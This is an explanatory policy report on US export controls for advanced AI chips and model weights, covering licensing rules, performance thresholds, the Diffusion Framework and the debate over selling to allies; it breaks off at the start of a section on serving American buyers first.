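# Effects of loosening export controls on advanced chips and model weights for allies

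## How American export controls on chips and AI models work

Export controls require sellers to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or knowledge abroad. The United States has long used them to keep militarily useful technology from its rivals. Since October 2022 it has applied them to accelerators, the chips that companies use to train and run AI models, and it has at times restricted the models as well. China is the main target, but buyers in other countries can resell chips to Chinese companies or rent them out over a network, so the rules also apply to companies in Germany, Japan, South Korea and other friendly states. People disagree about how far Washington should ease the rules for these states. Some expect easier exports to tie allies to American products and keep the United States ahead, while others expect computing power, production and know-how to move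 abroad.

### Selling a server to Frankfurt

If an American company sells a server with eight Nvidia H100 accelerators to a data-centre operator in Frankfurt, the sale falls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules.

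The seller first classifies the product under an Export Control Classification Number, such as 3A090 for powerful accelerators or 4A090 for computers that contain them. The seller then checks the destination. BIS requires a licence to send these items to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which raise national-security or missile concerns or face an American arms embargo. Since 19 November 2026 it has also required one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Germany is not among any of these countries, so a sale there does not require a licence on the basis of destination.

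A sale to Germany can still require a licence because of who the customer is. If the Frankfurt operator has a Chinese parent company, the seller needs a licence even if the server will never leave Germany. This became less certain after BIS stopped enforcing a broader rule in 2025, but in May 2026 BIS confirmed that the requirement had stayed in force (Mondaq, 2026). The seller must also ask how the operator will use the chips, because the remote access rule of November 2026 also requires a licence for hardware in data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. If the operator is German-owned and its customers are German, the seller can ship without applying for a licence.

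If a sale needs a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, and officials review the application under a stated policy of presumed approval, presumed denial or case-by-case judgement. A licence exception is a standing permission to skip the application if the sale meets stated conditions, though the licence requirement itself remains in place. For example, the Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) exception covers many sensitive goods for close allies. An exporter using it keeps records and reports each shipment to the government, but does not have to wait for a decision.

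Few exceptions cover the most powerful accelerators. One is Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2025), lets companies send chips abroad for development, production and storage, except to countries under an arms embargo. This matters because companies often make, package and test chips in several countries.

The government can therefore loosen a control in three ways that feel much the same to a buyer but differ in law. It can drop the licence requirement, as it has for the Frankfurt sale. It can keep the requirement but write an exception, whose conditions it can tighten later. Or it can leave the rules unchanged and approve more licence applications.

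### Which countries count as allies

The EAR sorts countries into lettered groups, mainly to determine which licence exceptions an exporter may use. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 states to coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods, and Group A:1 contains all of them except Malta, Russia and Ukraine. Group A:5 countries get the most favourable treatment the EAR offers under licence exceptions, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026). BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* lists Germany, Japan and South Korea in both groups. Group D:5 contains the countries under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) counts 22 of them, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The chip rules treat Macau the same way as these countries, although it is not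 in D:5.

These groups only loosely match the everyday idea of an ally. The United Arab Emirates joined A:5 in July 2026, but the benefits for chips are limited to its government and to companies that BIS has approved. Israel is in neither A:1 nor A:5, which affects its chip designers because BIS now wants to know who designed an advanced chip before a foreign factory may ship it. Designers headquartered in Taiwan or in an A:1 or A:5 country can qualify as "authorized", but Israeli ones cannot, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Without individual approval from BIS, an Israeli designer faces a licence requirement.

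### After the server arrives

The servers remain under American jurisdiction after they reach Germany. If the Frankfurt operator wants to sell them to a company in Malaysia three years later, it needs a licence from BIS, even though no American takes part in the deal. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines a shipment of controlled items from one foreign country to another as a re-export. A sale to another company inside Germany counts as an in-country transfer, and the checks on the customer and the use apply again.

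An export can also occur without anything leaving the United States. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil is a "deemed export" to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. SEMI (2026), the chip industry's trade association, lists e-mails, training sessions and factory tours among the ways this can happen. If the Frankfurt operator sends an engineer to California for training, teaching the engineer to run the server is not an export, because using hardware reveals no controlled technology. Showing the engineer the chip's unpublished design documents may be an export, to Germany if the engineer is German and to China if the engineer is Chinese. Whether that release needs a licence depends on the technology and the country.

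The H100 is an American design, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it in Taiwan, so a chip shipped from there to Frankfurt never enters the United States. The foreign direct product rule still brings it under the EAR. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* sets two tests, and a foreign item needs to meet only one. The first is whether the item is the direct product of listed American technology or software, such as chip-design programs. The second is whether it comes from a plant in which some essential piece of equipment, even testing equipment, is itself the product of such technology. Leading chip plants depend on American tools, so the second test covers nearly every advanced accelerator, whoever designed it.

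The version of this rule for advanced chips once applied only to chips bound for certain countries or companies. It now applies worldwide, and BIS kept that scope in November 2026. A chip covered by the rule stays covered after a German manufacturer builds it into a server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The EAR can cover an item without requiring a licence, and this server can go to France without one. But the rule makes "design-out", where a foreign maker removes American parts to escape American rules, much harder for accelerators than for most products. A European chip designed to replace Nvidia's would also have to be made in a factory free of American equipment.

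### The stricter regime for arms

The State Department controls weapons and other military items under a separate regime, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which covers everything on the US Munitions List. Exporters need the department's approval for almost every destination, including allies, with narrow exemptions. A foreign manufacturer that builds even one ITAR part into its own product needs approval before selling that product to another country, whereas the EAR usually allows a small share of American content in foreign goods. ITAR is also stricter about deemed exports. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a release of technical data counts as an export to every country where the recipient holds or has held citizenship, or holds permanent residency.

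Moving an item from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list therefore loosens controls on it. In the 2010s, the government moved many satellites and military parts in a programme called Export Control Reform. Exporters can send much of this equipment to A:5 countries under STA, without waiting for a licence. The
 move also reduces American control over foreign products. If a foreign satellite is made directly from American satellite technology that is now on the Commerce list, the foreign direct product rule for satellites covers it only when it is going to an arms-embargoed or heavily sanctioned country. The rule does not cover a sale between two allies.

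The Commerce Department has regulated exports of AI accelerators from the start. The evidence on satellites and munitions comes from ITAR, a stricter regime than any AI chips have faced, so it applies less directly to chips.

### Measuring a chip

BIS decides whether a chip is powerful enough to control mainly by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

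MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The factor of 2 is there because manufacturers count each step as two operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers in the calculation. If a chip handles several sizes, the highest result counts.

Nvidia's data sheet lists the standard server version of the H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros in the data. The EAR excludes sparsity, which halves the figure to about 989.5. Nvidia counts each multiply-accumulate step as two operations, so this figure already equals the formula's 2 × MacTOPS, and the result is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. Calculations with 8-bit numbers run twice as fast and give the same result, 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

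The main threshold in 3A090 is 4,800, and an H100 has more than three times that. The eight chips in the Frankfurt server total about 127,000. The remote access rule sets a limit of 12 million for a whole data centre or a linked group of them, which is about 758 H100s or 95 such servers. The Vanguard USA, citing the news site TechCrunch, gives a rounded figure of 750 chips.

A buyer could easily get around a limit on TPP alone by combining many small chips that each stay below it. In October 2023 BIS therefore added a second test, performance density, which divides TPP by the area of the chip. Neither number reflects memory, which often limits how fast a model runs. When BIS eased the review of some sales to China in January 2026, it capped memory bandwidth as well as TPP, which it capped at 21,000, according to JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

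A fixed performance threshold also restricts more chips over time, even if no official decides that it should. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, which is roughly a sevenfold gain in four years. At that pace, a threshold that covered only the best chips in 2022 covers much of the ordinary range by 2026.

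### Why weights are different

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training, and they fit on a few hard drives. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model, alter it and pass it on.

Export controls on model weights can work only before the first copy leaves the developer's control. Copying weights costs almost nothing and takes nothing from the original holder, and a copy can cross borders in minutes without passing through customs. Chips are physical goods, so each one sold to a buyer in Frankfurt leaves one fewer for everyone else. A country that relies on American accelerators also has to keep buying them as they age, which lets the US government threaten to stop sales. Once a country has downloaded a model, it has that model permanently, though it will want the next one.

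Export law treats having a copy of a model differently from using it. BIS has long held that making software available for download abroad is an export, but letting foreigners use it on an American server is not, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Frankfurt company that sends questions to a closed model in Virginia gets answers but not the weights, whereas it can download the weights of an open-weight model. The Diffusion Framework of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but not those of open-weight models. BIS never enforced it. In June 2026 the government instead controlled models through a directive to one developer, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

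### What "lead" and "moving abroad" can mean

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the EAR, ties national security to American leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing, so officials who restrict a product are also supposed to protect the industry that makes it. When BIS invited comments on its first chip controls, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. BIS (2023) replied that it shared the concern about controls that disadvantage only American companies. Both sides wanted to keep a lead, but "a lead" and "production moving abroad" can each mean several things, which the Frankfurt sale helps distinguish.

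| Outcome | What one would measure | Effect of the Frankfurt sale |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in capability | How far the best American chips and models are ahead of the best foreign ones | None directly |
| Lead in computing power | The American share of the world's accelerators, weighted by performance | Lowers the share on American soil |
| Lead in sales | American companies' share of accelerator sales | Raises it |
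| Foreign makers taking sales | Orders that go to non-American suppliers | Prevents one, if the buyer had an alternative |
| Data centres going up abroad | Capacity outside the United States | Adds to it |
| American firms relocating | Factories, laboratories and headquarters that leave | None |

When an American company sells chips abroad, the sale raises the American share of chip sales but lowers the share of computing power located in the United States. One person can therefore cite Nvidia's revenue to show that the American lead is safe while another cites new data centres in the Gulf to show that it is shrinking, and both may have their facts right. Ownership complicates the count further, because a data centre in Frankfurt may belong to an American cloud company.

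Different kinds of lead also do not reliably grow and shrink together. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the best data-centre chips of Nvidia, AMD and Intel year by year and found that Nvidia's performance advantage was narrowing, but not enough to force a major shift in the market, which Nvidia still dominated. All three companies are American, so the comparison is not evidence about the United States' lead over China or any other country.

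Lost sales, relocated factories and the location of new data centres are separate outcomes, and each needs its own evidence. If a French satellite maker takes orders away from an American rival, that is evidence of lost sales, but it does not show that the rival moved its factory and has no bearing on where anyone will build data centres. The term "production" needs particular care with accelerators, because most were already made in Taiwan before the controls began.

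### From October 2022 to today

- **7 October 2022:** BIS introduces its first controls on advanced accelerators and chipmaking equipment for China.
- **17 October 2023:** BIS adds the performance-density test and, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) reports, extends the licence requirement to more than 40 countries, among them Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.
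- **29 March 2024:** BIS issues corrections, including a new licence exception for certain less powerful chips, which Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024) describes as changes at the margins.
- **December 2024:** BIS adds new foreign direct product rules and controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that accelerators need.
- **15 January 2025:** BIS publishes the Diffusion Framework, with a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and a control on closed model weights.
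- **16 January 2025:** BIS sets extra checks for the companies that manufacture and package advanced chips.
- **13 May 2025:** BIS announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Framework.
- **January 2026:** BIS begins to review sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 case by case, where it had presumed denial.
- **31 May 2026:** BIS confirms that companies with Chinese parents need licences wherever they are.
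- **June 2026:** The government issues its directive to Anthropic.
- **10 July 2026:** BIS moves the United Arab Emirates into group A:5, as Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) records.
- **19 November 2026:** With BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the agency formally rescinds the Diffusion Framework, restricts remote access and adds five countries to the licence list.

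As of December 2026, a company in Germany, Japan or South Korea can buy American accelerators for its own use without a licence, in any quantity, and no general rule requires one for model weights. The sale does require a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, another D:5 country or Macau, if the chips will serve such companies remotely above the 12-million limit, or if the chips come from a designer that BIS has neither approved nor authorised. The buyer also needs a licence to send the chips on to a country where BIS requires one. The rules are stricter for partner states such as Singapore and the Emirates. A supplier needs a licence to sell to a buyer in Singapore unless the buyer is American-owned and the supplier reports the sale, and to a buyer in the Emirates unless the buyer is part of the government or on BIS's approved list.

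## The case for selling to allies with few restrictions

The Trump administration, the large American chipmakers and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, all want American companies to sell AI technology to allies with few restrictions. William Kimmitt, the Commerce Department's under secretary for international trade, said in *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) that the United States will keep its lead in AI only if it can "export our AI to allies around the world". Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade group, publicly opposed the Diffusion Framework in January 2025. ITIF wants as few controls as possible even on sales to China.

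The administration wants to keep some restrictions. In November 2026, it added five countries to the licence list while saying it was still committed to "the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

The argument for easy exports has four premises:

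1. Sales abroad pay for research.
2. Research keeps American products ahead.
3. Customers who build on American hardware and software find it costly to leave.
4. A customer whom Washington turns away buys from a foreign competitor, which then has more money for its own research.

### Do foreign sales pay for research?

Chipmakers spend heavily before they sell anything. ITIF's *Export Controls Shrink the Global Markets U.S. Semiconductors Need to Survive* cites a McKinsey estimate that designing a chip for the 5-nanometre manufacturing process costs about $540 million, against $175 million for the older 10-nanometre one. ITIF imagines a company that spends $400,000 before making its first unit, then $10,000 on each unit, which it sells for about $14,500. If export controls limit it to 75 sales, it loses $62,500. If it can make 100 sales, it earns $50,000. If it also puts 20% of its revenue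 into new research, it needs 250 sales to break even. ITIF was writing about China, but the same arithmetic applies to sales to allies.

Nvidia's accounts give a real example. The figures below come from *NVIDIA Corporation — Consolidated Financial Statements*, and each fiscal year ends in January.

| Fiscal year | Revenue | Research and development | Research as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
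| 2024 | $60.9 billion | $8.7 billion | 14.2% |
| 2025 | $130.5 billion | $12.9 billion | 9.9% |
| 2026 | $215.9 billion | $18.5 billion | 8.6% |

If stricter rules had cost Nvidia $10 billion of sales to allies in fiscal 2026, and the company had still spent the same share of revenue on research, its research spending would have been about $860 million lower. That probably overstates the effect, because research spending grew more slowly than revenue. Between fiscal 2025 and 2026, each additional $10 billion of revenue came with about $650 million of additional research spending, or 3.5% of the 2026 research budget.

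Nvidia might not have cut research at all. In fiscal 2026 it made about $130 billion of operating profit after paying for production, research and overheads. At the same profit margin on each chip, its sales could have fallen by about 85% before it failed to cover its costs. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, about three times its operating expenses of $9.2 billion.

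Supporters can reply that companies set research budgets by the sales they expect, as well as by the cash they have. A new chip design that would pay for itself in a world market might not do so in a smaller one. Most chipmakers are also less able than Nvidia to maintain research spending when sales fall. American chip companies as a whole spent 17.7% of their revenue on research in 2024, about twice Nvidia's recent share. Research therefore probably depends more on sales at a small chip designer than at Nvidia, which dominates the debate.

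A refused sale may also cost the seller nothing if another customer is waiting for the same chip. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and at the time its interim chief executive, said in November 2026 that demand still exceeded supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. The company forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre computing chips to China. If an operator in Frankfurt gave up on buying a server because of a new licence requirement, the server would go to the next buyer, perhaps in Texas, and Nvidia would earn the same.

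This objection holds only while the number of chips is fixed. Nvidia books components and factory capacity years ahead, and Tom's Hardware reports that these commitments reached $390 billion in October 2026, up from $119 billion six months earlier. If Nvidia expected to lose its allied customers for good, it would presumably book less and have fewer chips to sell a few years later. During a shortage, a three-month wait for a licence therefore wouldn't reduce Nvidia's sales, but a rule that lasts ten years probably would.

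A seller can also end up with chips that nobody else wants. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with earlier rules on sales to China. When the government then required a licence for it, the company took a $4.5 billion charge, partly for unsold stock (The Energy Mag, *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales*, 2026). Allies buy the same models as American customers, so Nvidia could sell most of the chips meant for them to other customers.

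### ITIF's estimate of what losing China would cost

Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, estimated for ITIF what would happen if American companies lost the entire Chinese market for chips of every kind. The model has three steps:

- **Lost sales:** Chinese customers bought $151 billion of chips in 2024, and American companies supplied about half, or $77 billion. Long removes all of these sales.
- **Foreign gains:** Long gives the lost sales to companies in other countries, in proportion to their share of the world market for each type of chip.
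- **Lost research:** Long assumes that American companies keep spending 17.7% of their revenue on research, so research falls by about $14 billion, or 24%.

Long also models smaller losses. If American companies lost a tenth of their sales in China, research spending would fall by about $1 billion, and if they lost half, by about $7 billion. Ten years after a complete loss, they would have about 40% of the world chip market instead of 48%.

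In the model, research spending falls by 24% because revenue falls by 24% and Long holds the ratio between them fixed. The model therefore shows how large the effect would be if research spending moved in proportion to revenue, but it is not evidence that spending moves that way. Long calls the fixed ratio conservative, arguing that companies usually spend a smaller share of revenue on research when revenue falls. But at Nvidia, the share fell while revenue more than tripled.

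Chinese companies would pick up only about $9 billion of the $77 billion in lost American sales. South Korean companies would gain $21 billion, European Union companies $15 billion, Taiwanese companies $14 billion and Japanese companies $12 billion. The South Korean figure is probably too high, because Long assumes that American companies supply half of every type of chip China buys, including memory, where they have only about a quarter of the world market. Even so, most of the lost sales would go to companies in friendly countries, so they count as losses if the aim is to protect American companies, but not if it is to keep the United States and its friends ahead of China.

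The calculation from lost revenue to lost research also applies to sales to allies, with the same weakness. The size of the loss would differ, because Long assumes the loss of every sale of every kind of chip, while the rules under debate for allies are caps, licences and conditions on accelerators. Long's smallest scenario is therefore a closer guide than the $77 billion.

The assumption that foreign companies would pick up the lost sales applies least well to allies. Long assumes that Washington does not use the foreign direct product rule. Under that rule, a German buyer refused an Nvidia chip could not get around the refusal by ordering a European design made by TSMC, because the same licence requirement would apply.

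### Does research keep American products ahead?

Spending more on research does not guarantee a better chip. Intel spent about $16 billion on research in 2023, nearly twice what Nvidia spent over roughly the same period, yet Nvidia still led by a wide margin in accelerators. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia's performance advantage over AMD and Intel was narrowing even though Nvidia's research budget was growing.

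Supporters can fairly answer that the lead might have shrunk faster with less research. Their argument depends on the difference between Nvidia's chips today and the chips it would have made on a smaller budget, which nobody can observe directly. It is reasonable to think that research helps, but much harder to say how much another $650 million adds to the lead when a company already spends $18.5 billion.

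Foreign sales also help pay for know-how outside the United States. Product costs took up about 29% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026, and its suppliers include TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung and SK hynix in South Korea. Larger exports of American chips therefore help these companies finance their next factories.

### Why customers might find it hard to leave

President Trump's executive order on AI exports is meant to have American AI technologies "adopted worldwide" and to "secure our continued technological dominance", as CyberScoop quotes it. The order's supporters expect customers who start with American technology to stay with it.

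Software is the main reason chip buyers stay with a supplier. Suppose the Frankfurt operator's engineers write programs with CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its accelerators. To switch to another manufacturer's chips, they have to adapt the code, check that it still gives the right results and learn new tools. They may also have to replace the equipment that links the chips together. Switching becomes harder and more expensive as they build more on CUDA.

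Some software makes it easier to switch to another company's chips. Programmers who use Meta's PyTorch or Google's TensorFlow can often run a model on different makes of chip with fewer changes. The technology trade association CCIA (2025) lists both frameworks among the achievements of American companies in its comments on the administration's export plans. Nvidia's largest customers are also designing their own accelerators. When an analyst asked Kress in November 2026 whether Nvidia would accept lower profits to defend its market share against these chips, she avoided the question, according to Tom's Hardware.

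Those competitors are mostly American, however. A German company that gives up Nvidia's chips and rents Google's still depends on the United States. The U.S. government may therefore benefit from stronger lock-in than any one company does.

The argument that selling chips locks customers in is in tension with the fear of foreign competitors. If customers find it very hard to switch suppliers, foreign competitors gain little when a German company is refused new Nvidia chips. But if customers can switch easily, selling them more chips today will not keep them. In Long's model, foreign companies take every lost sale in the first year, although Long also writes that they would need significant time to catch up with American designs.

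Customers who are only starting to build AI infrastructure have little code to rewrite for different chips, so a refusal may send them to a Chinese supplier, and their later investment would then tie them to that supplier. On this reasoning, easy exports matter more in countries that are building their first large AI data centres than in Germany or Japan, where companies have used Nvidia's chips for years. Some of these newer markets are also where US officials worry most about diversion. BIS cited a higher-than-normal risk of diversion when it added Brazil, Malaysia and three other countries to the licence list.

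### Where a refused customer goes

ITIF argues that losing a sale to a Chinese company costs an American company revenue and also strengthens its competitor, which can spread its fixed costs over more chips, lower its prices and invest more in the next generation. Supporters often point to the fall in American satellite sales after Congress tightened controls in 1999, although people disagree about how much the controls contributed.

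A competitor can win these customers only if it has enough good accelerators to sell, and Huawei's capacity to supply foreign buyers is in doubt. Customers can also wait for a licence, accept the conditions attached to one, or rent computing power from an American cloud company. Supporters of looser controls answer that a competitor's capacity can grow, and that guaranteed foreign orders would help it raise money for new factories. The risk of losing customers is therefore greater with a long-lasting refusal than with a licence whose conditions most buyers can meet.

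### The American AI Exports Program

The administration is putting these ideas into practice mainly through the American AI Exports Program, which the Commerce Department launched in October 2025. MeriTalk reports that the program follows the administration's AI Action Plan, which called for "secure, full-stack AI export packages" for allies. By November 2026 the department had renamed the program the American SI Exports Program, after "Super Intelligence", the administration's new term for AI.

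Groups of companies, called consortia, apply with a package that covers five layers. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) lists them as:

- **Hardware:** chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services.
- **Data:** the systems that prepare and label it.
- **Models:** the AI models themselves.
- **Security:** protection for the models and systems.
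- **Applications:** software for uses such as health care, finance or government.

An American company without a foreign parent must lead each consortium. Companies from allied countries may join, but Chinese companies may not. The department expects at least 51% of the hardware's value to come from work done in the United States, though it can make exceptions. That share may be hard to reach for packages built around accelerators made in Taiwan. Americans must normally own most of the company behind the AI model, but an open-weight model from an allied country can qualify if an American company installs and supports it. The department can also let a foreign "national champion" supply the main hardware or the model, but only in a package for its home country. A French developer's closed model could therefore be included in a package for France but not in one for Japan.

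The government offers the chosen consortia introductions to foreign officials, faster review of licence applications and referrals to federal lenders. It does not promise them BIS licences, loans or foreign customers. The programme does not change the export rules. Faster review would not help the Frankfurt sale, which needs no licence, but it could help sales in the Emirates or Singapore, where many buyers still need licences.

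Companies submitted 78 applications before the window closed, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November 2026, the department named the first 33 consortia. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026) counts 19 lead companies among them and notes that selection brings government support but no export contract. Salesforce leads one consortium, whose package combines Salesforce's cloud platform and data tools with AI agents that run on Salesforce's and other companies' models (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for support on a single deal without offering all five layers.

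Washington signed a separate government-to-government chip agreement with Qatar on 23 November. It allows exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

The programme strengthens the American position only if it wins sales that companies would not have made without it. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warns that the programme could end up approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, is more concerned about projects that nobody needs. It recommends that Commerce look for evidence of lasting demand before supporting a package. As an example, it cites a one-gigawatt data centre in Kenya, planned by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, that has reportedly stalled.

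## The case for attaching conditions and keeping computing power at home

Many people who want partner states to use American chips still think Washington should attach conditions to the sales. They would let a data-centre operator in Poland or the Emirates buy accelerators if it guards them against theft, reports their location and limits its dealings with Chinese companies. Others care more about where the chips end up, and want chipmakers to serve American buyers before foreign ones, or want foreign buyers to pay for data centres in the United States as well as in their own countries.

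These aims can conflict. A well-guarded data centre in Warsaw that serves only Polish hospitals would satisfy someone worried about China, but it would still hold computing power that could have gone to Texas. An Emirati investment in Texas would add computing power in the United States but would not make the chips in Abu Dhabi more secure.

### The reasoning behind the Diffusion Framework

The Biden administration's Diffusion Framework of January 2025 was a detailed attempt to sell with conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reasoned in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that any export of advanced AI technology adds some risk of theft or diversion, even if the buyer is trustworthy and the country is an ally with strong export controls. It also wrote that other countries need large quantities of chips to get the full benefit of AI, and that American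 developers might have to build big clusters abroad to stay ahead. BIS therefore aimed the rule at clusters large enough to train the most advanced models and tried to leave smaller purchases alone.

Earlier chip controls depended mainly on the destination and the customer, but the Framework's controls also depended on quantity. The Framework required a licence for every destination, then eased that requirement to different degrees for three tiers of countries.

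The top tier consisted of eighteen allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company based in one of them could buy as many chips as it liked for use there after signing a one-time certificate. The company promised not to resell the chips to companies from outside the group, or rent those companies enough computing power to train a frontier model, unless BIS agreed. If a buyer's purchases reached 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s, the seller also had to send BIS the certificate.

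BIS said it chose places whose governments act against diversion and whose companies would use AI in ways that serve common interests. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, describes the group as America's closest intelligence partners, close NATO allies and countries with key roles in the AI supply chain, such as Japan and the Netherlands.

BIS kept its strict rules for the bottom tier, which contained the arms-embargoed countries and Macau. All other countries fell into the middle tier and faced caps.

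### What Poland could have bought

Poland, a NATO ally and a member of the European Union, was in the middle tier. The rule gave each country in that tier a cap of 790,000,000 TPP for 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, which gives:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips

*Silent Saboteurs* (2025), by the research firm Rhodium Group, gives the same figure, rounded to 50,000 H100s. BIS would have presumed approval of licences until Poland reached the cap and refused them afterwards. Because the cap measured computing power, it would have allowed fewer chips as chips improved. About 12,500 chips with four times the H100's TPP would have filled it.

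Poland could have obtained more chips by other routes:

| Route | Limit in the rule | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer's small orders, without a licence | 26.9 million TPP a year | 1,700 a year |
| All licensed buyers in Poland together, 2025–2027 | 790 million TPP | 49,900 |
| The same, if Poland's government gave security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion TPP | 99,800 |
| One approved national operator, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion TPP | 100,000 |
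| One approved national operator, 2027 | 5.06 billion TPP | 319,900 |

Chips that went to approved operators did not count against the country's cap, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. From the second quarter of 2025, a single approved operator in Poland could therefore have owned more computing power than the cap allowed all licensed buyers there combined. The bureau wrote that the low cap would encourage companies to meet the conditions for approval.

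Those conditions required operators to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for cloud services that handle unclassified data, and further rules on staff, ownership and supply chains. Operators also had to disclose business with government or military bodies in embargoed countries, including China. Even operators that met these conditions faced limits, which BIS set about twelve months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

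Cloud companies based in the United States or the eighteen allies could apply for a "universal" approval, which let them build almost anywhere outside the bottom tier. They could place no more than 25% of their computing power in the middle tier and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. An American company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could have put up to 500,000 abroad, including up to 250,000 in the middle tier, of which up to 70,000 could be in a single country such as Poland.

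The Framework's 7% limit was a security condition that reduced the risk of relying too heavily on any one partner state. The 50% limit applied even to data centres in London or Tokyo, which BIS considered low-risk, so its purpose was instead to keep computing power on American soil.

### Who defended it and who objected

*The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, defends the rule on the grounds that cloud companies build where power is cheap, construction is easy and governments offer incentives. Those places may not be reliable US partners and may be hard to insulate from Chinese influence. Without a rule, companies could choose where to build strategically important computing power based on the price of electricity.

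Rhodium Group infers that the Framework also aimed to make other countries depend on American AI infrastructure and standards before China could make enough chips to offer an alternative. ITIF also worries about competition from China but favors selling quickly to win customers before China does, while the Framework's supporters would set conditions while buyers still have few other choices.

Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the eighteen allies. The European Commission immediately objected to the limits on the other 17, arguing that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

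The rule would have divided the EU's single market because its restrictions depended on where a company had its headquarters as well as where it operated. A German-owned operator in Frankfurt could have used the exception for allies, but a Polish-owned one could not. Even the German-owned operator would have needed permission from BIS to rent a Polish AI company enough computing power to train a frontier model. European governments that wanted companies to share large computing centres across borders would have needed American consent for some of that sharing.

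Critics also attacked the uniform cap. *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, points out that India would have had the same allocation as the Solomon Islands. Switzerland and Saudi Arabia would also have had that amount, so the cap did not reflect a country's needs or its risk. BIS could answer that large buyers were supposed to seek approval as operators, and that the cap applied only to those who did not.

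Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* argues that the rule would create an artificial shortage in about 150 countries and then let a few American companies decide who got the limited supply. Large cloud companies already had the lawyers and security staff to pass an intensive review, so they would probably have qualified sooner than a new Polish operator. A policymaker who wants other countries to depend on American companies might see that as an advantage, but it would have given Poland a reason to complain.

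According to Morrison Foerster, BIS dropped the rule in May 2025 amid protests from industry and from allies and partners. The caps never applied to any country, so nobody can say whether buyers would have sought approval, rented from American companies or looked for other suppliers.

Some of the Framework's ideas survive in the rule of November 2026, which has no country caps. An exporter must now be able to show how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control them. According to Holland & Knight, if the data centre does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use. In practice, even an operator in Frankfurt has to tell its supplier about its customers. The exemption for American-owned buyers in Singapore and the four other newly restricted countries gives those buyers an advantage over local operators,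 much as the universal approvals would have.

### Serving American buyers first

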